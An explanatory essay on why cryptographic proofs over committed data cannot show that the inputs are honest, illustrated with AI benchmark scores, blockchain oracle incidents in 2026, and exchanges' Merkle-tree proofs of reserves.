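# The input honesty problem: what proofs over committed data and evaluations cannot show

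## What a proof over committed data shows and what it leaves open

A cryptographic proof can convince someone that a computation ran correctly on data they never see. For example, a company can show that its AI model scored 90% on a test without revealing the model or the questions, and a hedge fund can show that it is solvent without disclosing its portfolio. Academic cryptographers developed the idea in the 1980s, and it has since become practical in several industries, according to ZKProof (2022), a community effort to set standards for such proofs.

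The proof shows that the computation was run correctly on the committed data, but it does not show where the data came from. If the company picked easy questions, or the fund listed assets it does not own, running the computation correctly on those inputs still produces a valid proof. The input honesty problem (a descriptive label, not a standard term) is that a valid proof does not establish that the data are what their owner says they are.

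### Commitments and proofs

The prover makes a claim and supplies the proof, and the verifier checks it. Because the data stay secret, the prover first publishes a commitment, a short value such as a hash (a fixed-length fingerprint of a file) that fixes the data so that nobody can change them later. Crépeau, in *Commitment*, compares this to Bob sealing a note in an envelope. Bob can no longer alter the note, so the commitment is binding, and nobody else can read it, so the commitment is hiding. In Crépeau's drawing the note is an IOU for $100, and sealing it fixes the wording but does not make Bob any more able to pay.

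A plain hash binds the prover to the data but may not hide it when there are few possible values. A century has only about 36,500 dates, so a stranger could uncover a hashed birthdate by hashing every date and looking for a match. Practical schemes therefore mix a random value into the commitment, and the prover keeps that value secret along with the data.

Suppose a woman wants to enter a website for adults without disclosing her birthday. She commits to a birthdate and sends a zero-knowledge proof that the committed date is at least 18 years ago. The website accepts the proof if the date is old enough and she follows the procedure. Soundness means that she has only a negligible chance of getting a proof accepted if the committed date is too recent. The proof is zero-knowledge because the website learns nothing about the date except that it is old enough.

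In this exchange, a 15-year-old can commit to a birth date in 1990, and the proof succeeds because that date is more than 18 years ago.

### The statement that the prover proves

Proofs about AI models have the same structure with larger inputs. Let D be the data, W the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), f the computation and r its result. The prover publishes f and r together with a commitment c to the data and a commitment k to the weights. It keeps D and W secret, and also the random values s and t that went into the commitments. Informally, the statement is that there exist data D and weights W that match the published commitments, and that f applied to them gives r. In symbols:

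There exist D, W, s and t such that Com(D; s) = c, Com(W; t) = k and f(W, D) = r.

Proving only that suitable values exist is slightly too weak. Hashes are shorter than the files they are computed from, so a great many files share each hash, and one with the desired result may well exist even if nobody could ever find it. Cryptographers therefore usually ask for knowledge soundness, which means that a prover whose proof passes must know suitable values. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026), a system for proving that a decision-tree model came out of a stated training procedure, defines its statement this way. The two commitments are public; the model, the dataset and the random values are private; and the prover must show that training on the dataset produces the model.

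The formula does not include the origin of D. D appears once in the commitment and once in f, and any string of bytes in the right format can fill both places. This is true across the field. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts the research into proofs of training on "committed" data, of test scores on a "declared" test set, and of single predictions on a "declared" input. Often the prover does the committing and declaring. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues) explicitly assumes that the trainer commits honestly. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) points out that earlier proofs of training give no cryptographic guarantee that the data came from approved sources.

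A verifier can ask for the proof to check more conditions. The proof in Melissaris and colleagues checks that every label in the training data is either 0 or 1, which keeps out malformed records. A lender that marks a repaid loan as a default still passes, since 1 is an allowed label. Melissaris and colleagues also suggest adding proofs that the data comply with outside restrictions, such as excluding certain copyrighted works, and argue that this prevents providers from manipulating data arbitrarily. That seems right for any rule that a program can check using the file and whatever list or register the verifier supplies, but a rule about where the file came from is not of that kind.

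### Genuine, representative and complete

People who rely on a proved result usually take for granted three things that the formula omits. They assume that the data are genuine, meaning that the records come from the source claimed and that nobody invented or altered them. They assume that the data are representative: the records reflect the population or use to which someone applies the claim. And they assume that the data are complete, so that nothing that belongs in the dataset is missing. (Cryptographers also use "completeness" for the property that honest provers with true statements pass, which has nothing to do with complete data.)

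Each assumption can fail for a model's training data, its test questions and its users' prompts.

| | Not genuine | Not representative | Not complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A vendor invents patient records and attributes them to a hospital. | All records come from one city hospital, and the vendor sells the model to rural clinics. | The vendor deletes the patients who reacted badly to treatment. |
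| Test set | The developer rewrites the answer key to agree with its model. | The questions are all school algebra, and the developer advertises skill in mathematics. | The developer drops questions that the model got wrong. |
| Prompts | Staff write polite requests and log them as customers' own. | The log covers English speakers, and the company quotes the result for every language. | The company removes the conversations that drew complaints. |

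These failures can occur separately. A hospital that deletes a random tenth of its records leaves its data incomplete but still roughly representative. A full and accurate register of one clinic's patients can be a poor guide to another's, and the same file may be representative for one claim and useless for another. Each property depends on something outside the file, whether its history, the people or tasks the claim concerns, or the records that should be there, but the function f receives only the file.

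### Proving 90% for a model that scores 70%

Suppose a developer privately runs its model on a test of 1,000 questions, and the model answers 700 correctly. The developer then picks 450 questions that the model got right and 50 that it got wrong, and puts them in a file with their official answers. It publishes a commitment c to this file and a commitment k to the model's weights. The function f runs the model on every question in the file and reports the share of its answers that match the official ones. The result r is 450/500, or 90%, and the developer produces a proof of it.

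Every check passes. The file matches c and the weights match k, because the developer computed both commitments correctly. The model gives those 500 answers, and 450 of them agree with the key. Soundness would have prevented the developer from proving a score of 91%, which takes 455 correct answers, and binding would have prevented it from substituting another file after publishing c. The verifier accepts a true statement and is mistaken only if it takes 90% for the model's score on the whole test. On the 500 questions that the developer left out, the model got 250 right, which is 50%.

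From the same run, the developer could have proved any score from 40% to 100%, in steps of 0.2 percentage points, instead of 90%. It could have reached 100% by picking 500 questions that the model answered correctly, or 40% by picking all 300 that the model missed plus 200 that it got right. In general, a prover who can pick n questions from a larger test can prove a perfect score as long as the model answered at least n of the test's questions correctly. Publishing the size of the file would not help much, because the verifier would learn that it holds 500 questions but could not tell that the original test had 1,000.

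The questions in this example are genuine, but the file is neither a complete record of the test nor a representative one. A random draw of 500 from the 1,000 would score 70% on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, so chance would practically never produce 90%. But the verifier can use this fact only if it knows the draw was random, and it has only the developer's word for that. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024), which presents a system for proving scores of this kind, calls results on a private benchmark "information-free in a vacuum".

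The proof still shows that the developer had a model that answers those 450 questions, and the developer can no longer deny which file it used. If a former employee later produces the list of 1,000 questions and a court orders the developer to open the commitment, the court can see that the developer selected the 450. Until then, the verifier has a correct score without knowing how the questions were chosen, and such a score can overstate the model's accuracy by much more than 20 points. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) certified over 99% accuracy on audit data for a model that got less than 30% right on fresh samples from the same distribution. They stress that the underlying cryptography is intact, because soundness applies to a fixed statement and that statement is about one particular audit set.

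### Why a better proof system does not help

Better engineering of the proofs cannot close this gap, as a comparison of two hypothetical worlds shows. In World A, the model answers 900 of the 1,000 questions correctly, and the developer draws 500 at random, of which the model gets 450 right. In World B, the model answers 700 of the 1,000 correctly, and the developer picks its 500 by hand as before. Suppose the 500 chosen questions, their answers, the weights and the random values are the same in both worlds, byte for byte. The worlds then differ in how the developer chose the file and in the other 500 questions, which the verifier never sees.

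Everything that the verifier receives depends on the file, the weights, the public function and the random choices of the two parties. All of these are the same in both worlds, or follow the same probabilities. The verifier therefore sees the same thing in both and must accept with the same probability in both. Write a for the chance that it wrongly rejects the honest developer of World A, and b for the chance that it wrongly accepts the dishonest one of World B. Since it accepts equally often in either world,

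a + b = 1.

A verifier that never rejects the honest developer always accepts the dishonest one. Its rates of false rejection and false acceptance add up to the same total as those of a verifier that ignores the proof and flips a coin.

The argument does not depend on how fast the prover is, how short the proof is or which mathematical problem its security rests on. A stronger proof system would not help, because it only makes false statements harder to prove, and the statement in World B is true. The conclusion also holds if the developer gives up secrecy and hands over the file and the weights in the clear, since the bytes still agree. A reader of the file might notice that the hard questions are missing, but only if they knew something about the test from another source.

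A verifier can demand proof that the data pass a statistical test for fabrication. This catches careless fabricators, because their files differ from honest ones. But if an honest developer could have produced the same file, the test gives the same result whether the data are genuine or fabricated.

The verifier may still have good reasons from outside the proof to think World A is more likely, such as that the developer has a reputation to lose or would face a heavy fine. But the proof is equally probable in both worlds, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and, by Bayes' rule, it doesn't change the odds between them.

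Some claims avoid the input honesty problem. One of ZKProof's examples is a proof that a chess position can arise in a legal game, without revealing the moves. It doesn't matter who thought of the moves or why, because any legal sequence that ends in the position makes the claim true. Age and solvency are facts about the world, so ZKProof's examples for them use certified data instead of whatever the prover enters. The age example uses a birthdate signed by a certification authority, and the solvency example uses certified bank records.

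### Anchors

The signed birthdate is an anchor: a fact about the inputs that someone other than the prover fixed or can check. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given file and that anyone can check with the matching public key. If the data arrive with a signature g from a source whose public key is p, the statement gains one condition:

There exist D, W, s, t and g such that Com(D; s) = c, Com(W; t) = k, f(W, D) = r, and g is a valid signature on D under p.

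The prover can show all of this without revealing the data or the signature. The 15-year-old now fails the check, because no authority has signed a certificate with a 1990 birthdate in that child's name. The two-worlds argument no longer applies, since the honest prover has a signed certificate that the dishonest one lacks. Garg and colleagues describe this kind of check for data that another model has processed, and expect it to take much less computation than the proof of training. Namazi and colleagues rely on signed metadata about the dataset.

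This exception fails if the source's signature appears in both worlds, because someone deceived the source, bribed it or stole its key. The verifier then can't tell the worlds apart, and has to trust the source that supplied the anchor instead of the prover. For example, if a registry clerk types the wrong year, a 15-year-old can get a valid proof of adulthood. Trusting the source is often a real improvement, since a registry has less reason to lie about one teenager's age than the teenager does, but the verifier still has to judge institutions and their incentives, which no proof can do for it.

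What a proof shows also depends on what the source signed. Suppose the publisher of the 1,000-question test signs each question separately. The developer can pick the same 500 as before, prove that each has a valid signature, and prove its 90%. The signatures show that those questions are genuine, but not that the developer left out the other 500. If the publisher instead signs the list of 1,000 as a whole, and the proof must cover everything on the list, the only score the developer can prove for this model is 70%. Even then, the signature does not show whether the questions resemble the work a customer wants the model to do.

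*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) is about proving that a model will perform well on new data. It leaves the authenticity of the training data to external authentication, trusted data sources or additional proofs. By the two-worlds argument, additional proofs can establish where the data came from only if they lead back to an anchor.

Besides a source's own signature, three kinds of anchor are common. In attestation, a device signs a statement about what code it ran or what it recorded, for example that the model was given all 1,000 questions. In sampling, someone other than the prover chooses which records to test, often using a nonce, a fresh random value that the prover could not predict. In custody, a party other than the prover, called a custodian, holds the data and controls access to them, so the developer cannot choose the 500 questions.

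## Blockchain data feeds and the oracle problem

Developers of blockchain applications ran into the input honesty problem early, and they call their version of it the oracle problem. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers, called nodes, maintain together without a central operator. Some blockchains, such as Ethereum, also store smart contracts, which are programs that hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. A smart contract for flight insurance could pay a passenger $500 if the airline cancels their flight. It can collect the premium and make the payment without an insurance company, but someone has to report the cancellation to it.

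### Why a smart contract cannot look up a fact

Every node runs the contract itself, and the nodes must agree on the result, so they all need the same inputs. Suppose the insurance contract could open the airline's website. One node might load the page at 9:00 and read "delayed", another might load it at 9:05 and read "cancelled", and a node that joined a year later and replayed the history might find no page at all. The nodes would disagree about who owns the $500. *SoK* (2021), a survey of 17 oracle systems, explains that blockchains therefore use only the data in the current transaction and what the ledger already stores.

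An oracle is a service that posts data from outside the blockchain to the ledger, so that every node reads the same value. If the oracle posts "cancelled" for a flight that landed on time, thousands of nodes will agree that the message reads "cancelled", that it came from the oracle's account and that the contract owes the passenger $500. None of them checks whether the flight landed. They would agree on the message whether it was true or false, so their agreement is no better evidence about the flight than one node's reading of the message.

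The nodes can reject a payment from someone who has no money, since the ledger records every balance, but it holds nothing against which they could check a flight. Caldarelli (2022), in *Formalizing Oracle Trust Models for Blockchain-Based Business Applications*, describes this as a privilege to bypass the consensus mechanism. Early Bitcoin developers were uneasy about it. Some of them called the use of outside data "cheating", according to Caldarelli (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*

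*SoK* gives a few reasons not to let an oracle run the whole insurance scheme, even though users have to trust it anyway. Users need less trust in an oracle that supplies one fact than in one that also controls the money and the rules. A respected institution that would never agree to run a financial platform may agree to publish data. And if the oracle is unreliable, replacing it may take less work than rebuilding the rest of the scheme.

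An application that uses an oracle can fail because the source was wrong or because something went wrong between the source and the contract. Caldarelli gives an example of the source problem, an Italian dairy cooperative that put production records on a blockchain to help customers recognise counterfeit cheese. The cooperative controlled its own records and had little reason to publish anything embarrassing, so it decided to register only products that an outside body had certified under Italy's protected-origin scheme. That certificate is an anchor in the sense of the previous section. But it covers only the cheese that the inspectors certified, and a counterfeiter can copy a QR code onto another cheese.

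A signature from the source would let recipients detect data tampering in transit. Most websites do not sign what they send, however, so researchers looked for a way to use ordinary web pages as evidence.

### Town Crier: reading the website from protected hardware

*Town Crier* (Zhang, Cecchetti and colleagues, 2016) proposed having a program read the data inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a processor that protects a computation from the machine's owner. Town Crier used Intel's version, SGX, which calls the protected region an enclave. The processor can attest to the code inside the enclave.

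For the flight insurance, the procedure goes like this:

1. Before relying on the service, the user checks the attestation, which ties a public key to an enclave running the published Town Crier code.
2. The insurance contract sends a request, with the flight number and date, to a Town Crier contract on the blockchain.
3. The enclave picks up the request and opens an encrypted connection to a flight-status website. It has no network access of its own, so an ordinary program on the same machine, the relay, carries the traffic.
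4. The enclave extracts the answer, signs it and sends it back to the blockchain, where the Town Crier contract passes it to the insurance contract.

The machine's owner controls the relay and can delay or drop messages, but cannot change the flight status, because the encrypted connection ends inside the enclave and the enclave signs the answer before sending it out. In tests with three applications, including flight insurance, the service responded in 0.2 to 1.3 seconds.

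Town Crier authenticates a statement that website Y served value X for a given request during a given time frame. Anyone who relies on that statement still has to trust Intel's hardware, the published code and the website. Zhang and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among several websites or several SGX machines in case one of them fails. If an airline lists a flight as cancelled by mistake and the other sites copy the airline, Town Crier will still deliver the mistake.

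### DECO: proving what a website sent

Attacks on SGX soon made some people reluctant to depend on it. In *DECO*, Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2019) set out to get the same kind of evidence without special hardware or changes to the website. Their opening example resembles the adult website example in the previous section. Alice wants to convince Bob that she is over 18, and a government licensing site holds her date of birth. She could send Bob a screenshot, but screenshots are easy to forge.

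A recording of her encrypted session looks like better evidence, but she can forge that as well. The reason lies in how TLS works, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser. At the start of a session the website proves its identity with a public-key signature, and the two sides agree on secret keys that both of them hold. After that, the website no longer signs anything. Each message m instead carries a tag t, computed from the message and a shared key k:

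t = MAC(k, m).

When Alice receives a message with a correct message authentication code (MAC) tag, she knows that the website sent it, because only she and the website have the key k and she did not write the message herself. Bob cannot draw the same conclusion, because Alice could use k to compute a correct tag for a message m′ with any birthdate she likes.

A zero-knowledge proof does not help Alice convince the verifier. Zhang and colleagues consider a simple scheme in which she hands over the encrypted recording and proves that it decrypts to messages with correct tags and a birthdate that makes her old enough. The proof is sound, and the encrypted recording works as a commitment because she can open it in only one way. The scheme still "fails completely", in their words, because she can make up messages and encrypt them before she commits.

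DECO prevents this by keeping the tag key from Alice until she has committed. Alice and Bob together play the part of a single browser, and the website notices nothing unusual:

1. During the handshake Alice and Bob each contribute a secret. The website ends up with the tag key k, Alice with a share a and Bob with a share b, such that k = a + b. Neither share alone reveals k.
2. Alice and Bob jointly compute the tag for her request, using a protocol in which neither learns the other's share and Bob does not learn the request. She sends it, and the website replies.
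3. Alice sends Bob the encrypted reply, which commits her to it.
4. Bob reveals b. Alice can now compute k and check the website's tags, but it is too late for her to change the reply.
5. Alice proves in zero knowledge that the reply she committed to has correct tags and contains a birthdate at least 18 years ago.

To forge a reply, Alice would have to produce a correct tag at step 3 without knowing k, which a MAC is designed to make infeasible. These steps are for one common type of TLS encryption. In another, a single key both encrypts and tags, and Alice and Bob split that key. Over an ordinary internet connection, the handshake took 2.85 seconds and the request 2.52 seconds. The proofs for three sample applications took between 3 and 13 seconds.

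Even a genuine reply can mislead if Alice shows only part of it. She could send her bank's help desk a message containing the words "balance: $5,000", open the page that displays her messages, and show Bob only those words, which the bank's server did send. DECO therefore also has Alice prove where the words appear in the page's structure, so that text from a message cannot pass for an account balance.

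DECO authenticates that a particular website sent particular data in a particular session. The user and a verifier each hold a share of the key, and the evidence convinces only people who trust the verifier, because a user who got the verifier's share early could have forged everything. A smart contract cannot take part in this two-party protocol, so oracle nodes must act as verifiers on its behalf, and the contract depends on them not to collude with the user. Using several nodes can reduce this risk. *VET Your Agent* (2025) applies the idea to AI agents. A semi-trusted notary helps to run the agent's session with a website and signs a commitment to the transcript, which the agent's owner can later show to others.

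The website's honesty remains an assumption no matter who holds the shares. In their formal definition of security, Zhang and colleagues assume the server is honest and treat its response as the ground truth.

### Several reporters, and votes with money at stake

Another approach is to ask several reporters and combine their answers. Suppose seven reporters each post a price and the contract takes the median, the fourth-highest value. Even if three of them lie, however extreme their prices, the median stays within the range of the honest reports. At least four reports are at or below the median and at least four are at or above it, so each group includes at least one honest report. Chainlink, the largest oracle network, combines responses from many independent nodes.

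The contract then trusts a majority of reporters instead of one, which helps only if the reporters are independent. One person may register under seven names. Lazy reporters may copy an answer that another has already posted, so some systems make everyone commit to an answer before anyone reveals one, as *SoK* describes. Even seven honest reporters will repeat the same error if they all read the same faulty exchange.

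Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, measured how much shared errors can reduce the benefit of combining models' answers. Three language models answered 1,189 questions about events whose outcomes were already known, using the same search results. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 83.4% for a vote weighted by the models' confidence. If three models were each right 82% of the time and erred independently, a simple majority would be right about 91% of the time (0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18). The models' errors were correlated, with coefficients between 0.53 and 0.69, so combining their answers added little. When the models debated, accuracy fell to about 76% because some switched from correct answers to those of more confident models.

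A price feed can use a median, but a question such as whether two countries have made peace calls for judgement. In UMA, an oracle system that the betting site Polymarket uses for such questions, someone proposes an answer and puts up a deposit. If nobody objects within a set period, between two hours and two days, the answer stands. According to Kota, people dispute about 1.5% of proposals. A disputed question goes to the holders of UMA's token, who commit to their votes before revealing them. Those who vote incorrectly lose some of their tokens.

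The ledger can authenticate who put up the deposit, who voted and with how many tokens, but it has no separate record of the right answer. In practice, a vote counts as incorrect if it goes against the majority, so a voter who expects the others to get a question wrong has a financial reason to get it wrong with them. The main protection against bribery is that buying enough tokens to control a vote should cost more than anyone could gain from it. This protection is weaker against people who already own the tokens, who are restrained mostly by the fear that a scandal would make their holdings worthless.

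### Bonzo and Ostium: invalid and valid signatures

Kota cites losses of over $400 million from 41 oracle attacks in 2022. Not all oracle failures are examples of the input honesty problem, though. Two similar-looking thefts from July 2026 show the difference.

Bonzo Lend is a lending service on the Hedera blockchain, where users deposit tokens as collateral and borrow against them. On July 10 an attacker deposited tokens worth a few dollars, submitted a hugely inflated price for them and borrowed about $9.05 million, as The Block reported in *Hedera lending protocol Bonzo Lend hit for $9 million* (2026). The price update should have carried a valid signature from the oracle company Supra, but a flaw in Supra's verifier contract let through a signature made entirely of zeros, so the attacker did not have to steal a key or break any cryptography. Supra repaired the contract, and Bonzo says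 it will reimburse users with support from the Hedera Foundation, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Bonzo Lend exploited for $9 million in oracle attack*.

This was a computation failure. The program should have accepted only prices signed by Supra, but it did not enforce that rule. Better engineering can fix such a fault, because a correct verifier would have rejected the update without any information about the token's price.

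Ostium, an exchange for leveraged bets on prices, lost $23.75 million five days later. The attacker gained access to the systems outside the blockchain that supplied Ostium's prices and used them to submit false reports of the bitcoin price. Trades against those prices produced artificial profits, which Ostium's contracts paid out of a pool that other users had funded. *Ostium $23.75M Price Report Signer Compromise Exploit (Explained)* (2026), by the security firm QuillAudits, describes the reports as forged but validly signed. Ostium's own investigation found no evidence of a flaw in its smart contracts, according to *Ostium blames off-chain breach for $24 million exploit* (The Block, 2026). Trading resumed on July 23, after Ostium moved to a new production environment. At the end of July, the company was still working on a recovery plan for the users who had funded the pool.

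Proving that Ostium's contracts checked every signature correctly would not have helped, because the signatures were valid. As in the two-worlds argument, the signature check cannot distinguish a true report from a false one when both have valid signatures. But bitcoin's price is closely watched, and anyone with a browser could have seen that the reported prices were wrong. Comparing each report with prices from separately run sources would probably have caught the false reports.

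### Nostra: a true report of a distorted market

An attacker exploited Nostra, a lending service on the Starknet blockchain, by manipulating the market behind its price feed. On September 17, 2026, Nostra announced that one account had borrowed about $3.5 million against the service's NSTR token at a manipulated price. The circulating supply of NSTR was worth only about $550,000 that morning, according to Rekt's *Nostra* (2026). The attacker had set up a small market for the token and distorted the price there. That price seems to have reached Nostra's oracle, Pragma, through a public data service, and Pragma's feed blended it with an accurate quote. According to one independent reconstruction, the resulting price was about 8,300 times the real one, and the collateral was actually worth $421.

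The small market really did quote that price, so nobody had to forge a report or steal a key. DECO or Town Crier could have authenticated the quote, but it did not reflect what anyone could have sold the tokens for. Aggregation offered little protection because there were too few quotes. The median of two quotes is their average, so one bad quote can move it by any amount.

Nostra had already paused borrowing against two other tokens in March 2025, after its oracle overstated their value about threefold. It admitted then that it had no fallback source. Pragma says it had also warned Nostra that the NSTR feed was high-risk. On September 23 Rekt reported that Nostra's lending market was still paused and that the company had not yet published a post-mortem.

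### Polymarket: a dispute about what the question means

On Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. One contract was on whether Strategy, a company known for accumulating bitcoin, would sell any of it by May 31, 2026. On June 1 Strategy disclosed in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had sold 32 bitcoin, for roughly $2.5 million, between May 26 and May 31.

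The contract had twice resolved to "No", and traders had challenged the result both times, arguing that the filing proved a sale before the deadline. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* reports that about 98.6% of the voting power in the final UMA vote still supported "No". Voters treated the date of the disclosure as decisive, COIN360 reported, so a parallel contract with a June deadline resolved to "Yes" based on the same sale.

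Two traders then sued Polymarket for breach of contract and deceptive practices, The Block reported on July 7 in *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). They allege that Polymarket changed the market's rules after the outcome was known, according to Le's *Traders Sue Polymarket Over Strategy Bitcoin Sale Bet* (2026). There appears to have been no ruling as of early December 2026.

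The parties disagreed about whether the contract required a sale by May 31 or public confirmation of one by May 31. They did not dispute that the filing was genuine or that Strategy had sold the bitcoin. An authenticated copy of the filing is consistent with either reading. The 98.6% majority for "No" does not mean that "No" had a 98.6% chance of being the right reading, because the voting rules reward people for agreeing with one another. Clearer wording would have helped, although contract writers can't easily foresee every ambiguity. In June 2026, a $345 million market on a peace deal between the United States and Iran stalled over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent". Nine token holders controlled half of the voting power over the answer, according to *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026). Such disputes continue. In early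 December, a contract on bitcoin wallets attributed to the currency's inventor went to final review after challenges to two proposed "Yes" answers, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*.

### Authenticated origin is weaker than truth

Like the registry's signature on a birthdate in the previous section, a DECO proof shows where a value came from, but the verifier still has to judge whether the source is right. Caldarelli makes the same point about an early oracle whose cryptographic proof of delivery could show that nobody had altered the data on the way, but not that the data were true.

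How much this matters depends on the source. Caldarelli gives the example of academic certificates that MIT signs and puts on a blockchain. The signature does not show that a graduate passed any exams, but hardly anyone expects MIT to issue false degrees, so knowing that MIT issued the certificate is nearly as good as knowing that the graduate earned it. Knowing that a price came from a tiny market that anyone can set up gives little reason to trust the price.

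### How far the analogy with AI evaluation goes

A proof of a benchmark score plays roughly the same role as the nodes of a blockchain, and the test file plays the role of the oracle's report. Each of the failures above has a plausible counterpart in benchmarking. Someone who breaks into an evaluator's systems could issue false results under the evaluator's valid signature, as happened with Ostium's prices. A genuine but unusually easy test resembles the market that misled Nostra. If a coding model's repair passes the official tests but breaks something the tests don't cover, two people can agree on everything the model did and still dispute whether it "solved" the task.

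Web proofs for AI agents have another limitation that price feeds mostly avoid. A notary can authenticate the transcript of one session, but someone who sees only that transcript can't tell how many other sessions there were. An agent that succeeds at a task one time in ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰). Its owner can then present a successful session with a valid proof and leave out the failures. Selective reporting is harder with a price feed because the contract needs a price at a given moment and a missing report is easy to notice.

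The analogy is weakest where the remedies depend on independent observers. Thousands of people can see the price of bitcoin, so a contract can compare their reports, and an outsider can challenge a false one by pointing to a public exchange. Usually only the developer, and perhaps its suppliers, have seen a private training set. If seven reporters all have to ask the developer what is in it, they provide only one independent observation, and taking their median adds nothing. A system of deposits and disputes has the same weakness, because challengers need evidence. The traders who challenged Polymarket could cite a public filing, but someone who doubts that a company left medical records out of its training data may have no such source.

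This is a difference of degree, and the number of independent observers varies within both blockchains and AI. NSTR also had few. A publicly available model has many, because anyone can ask it their own questions and publish the answers, so people would probably soon discover a false claim about its ability at school algebra. For an unreleased model or a secret test, outsiders can check only what the developer lets them see.

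One advantage of AI evaluation is that it allows more time for checking. A lending contract acts on a price within seconds, and a false price that stood for 45 minutes caused a $9 million loss at Bonzo. A hospital choosing a diagnostic model can spend weeks testing it on its own patients' records before it pays anything. But a false statement about private training data can stand for years if nobody outside the company can check it, whereas the next honest update corrected Bonzo's price.

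## Crypto exchanges proving that they hold enough reserves

Crypto exchanges, the companies through which many people buy and store digital currencies, keep private records too. But each customer knows one entry in those records, their own balance, and exchanges have built a system of proofs around that fact. In a proof of reserves, an exchange shows that it controls at least as many coins as it owes its customers. (Academics often call this a proof of solvency and use "proof of reserves" for the asset side alone.)

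Customers want proof of an exchange's reserves because they can't see their own coins. An exchange pools deposits in a few large accounts on the blockchain, and when one customer sells a bitcoin to another, the exchange usually just changes two numbers in its own database. If thieves take some of the coins, the exchange can keep operating until customers try to withdraw more than is left. The exchange Mt. Gox went bankrupt in 2014 with 744,000 bitcoin missing, a loss that had gone unnoticed for years, according to *Xiezhi*, Deng and Clark's proposal for a more compact proof.

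Few exchanges offered proofs of reserves until November 2022, when FTX, one of the largest exchanges, collapsed because it could not pay out its customers' deposits. Fortune (2022) reported that Changpeng Zhao, then head of the rival exchange Binance, called on exchanges to publish "Merkle-tree proof of reserves". By late December, Binance, Kraken, OKX and several others had proof-of-reserves systems running, according to Jump Crypto's *Statistical Attacks on Proof of Solvency* (2022).

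For a single currency, the claim is

A ≥ b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ,

where A is the number of coins the exchange controls and bᵢ is the balance of customer i. The left side has a good anchor, since anyone can look up the coins at a bitcoin address, and the exchange can show that it controls the address by signing a message with its private key. The balances on the right come from the exchange's own database, and an exchange that is short of coins has every reason to make them look smaller.

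### Merkle sum trees

The cryptographic version began with a proposal by the Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell, described in *Provisions* (Dagher, Bünz and colleagues, 2015). Suppose an exchange has four customers: Ann with 5 bitcoin, Ben with 3, Carla with 2 and Dev with 10.

1. For each customer, the exchange hashes the balance together with an account identifier and a random value. The balance and the hash form a leaf of the tree.
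2. It joins the leaves in pairs. The node above Ann and Ben holds their sum, 8, and a hash of that sum and the two hashes below it. The node above Carla and Dev holds 12 and a similar hash.
3. It joins those two nodes into a root, which holds the total, 20, and a final hash. The exchange publishes the root.

To check that the total includes her money, Ann needs her own random value, Ben's leaf and the node that holds 12. She computes her leaf, adds 5 and 3, hashes the result, adds 12, hashes again and compares the outcome with the published root. If they match, her 5 bitcoin are part of the 20. The work grows slowly with the number of customers, so with a million of them Ann would need only about 20 nodes besides her own. All customers have to compare against the same root, or the exchange could show each of them a different tree.

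An exchange can hide a shortfall in a bare sum tree by inventing a customer with a negative balance. If it has only 12 bitcoin left, it can put an account with a balance of −8 next to Dev's. The total falls to 12, and Ann, Ben and Carla still find their correct balances in the tree. Dev could notice the negative number beside his own, but everyone else sees only that the two accounts add up to 2. Ann can also see Ben's balance in the tree, and some exchanges cited such privacy problems as a reason to use a trusted auditor instead.

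Provisions solves both problems. The exchange commits to each balance b as gᵇhʳ, where g and h are public and r is a random secret. Multiplying two such commitments adds the balances inside them:

(gᵇ¹hʳ¹)(gᵇ²hʳ²) = gᵇ¹⁺ᵇ²hʳ¹⁺ʳ².

Anyone can therefore multiply all the commitments to get a commitment to the total without learning any individual balance. The exponents wrap around at a very large number q, like hours on a clock, so a balance of q − 8 would act as −8. To rule this out, the exchange commits to each of the 51 binary digits of every balance and proves that each digit is 0 or 1. Fifty-one digits can represent all the bitcoin that can ever exist, counted in the smallest unit, but are far too few to reach q. Invented customers can then only raise the total, so the exchange gains nothing by adding them.

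To prove its assets, the exchange hides its own addresses among many others on the blockchain, then proves that it knows the private keys to some of them and that the coins at those addresses add up to a committed amount. It then proves that its assets equal its liabilities, or exceed them if it wants to show a surplus. In tests with two million customers, the proof took a few hours to compute and was just under 20 gigabytes, but a customer could check their own entry in under 10 milliseconds.

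### Binance's current system

Binance, the largest exchange, started with a plain Merkle tree in November 2022. Its leaves contained only hashes, which protected privacy but meant that customers could not rule out negative balances. Binance acknowledged this when it added zero-knowledge proofs in February 2023. According to Binance's *Proof of Reserves* page, the proof now checks that every customer's balances count towards the published totals, that no customer's net balance is below zero, and that each update to the tree is valid. Customers can log in and open a verification page to see their record and balances on the chosen date.

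The rule covers net balances because Binance also lends. A customer who deposits $10,000, borrows two coins worth $1,000 each and sells one of them has a net balance of −1 in that coin, but the account is still worth $10,000 in total. The system handles customers in batches of 864, each taking about 110 seconds on one server. Binance estimated that 1,000 servers could cover tens of millions of accounts in two hours for about $1,000.

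Four days after the launch, the security firm Hacken found that the program did not cap coin prices. An exchange could have used an overflow to create fake customer debts and lower its proven liabilities without outsiders noticing. This was a computation failure, like the faulty signature check at Bonzo, and adding one range check fixed it.

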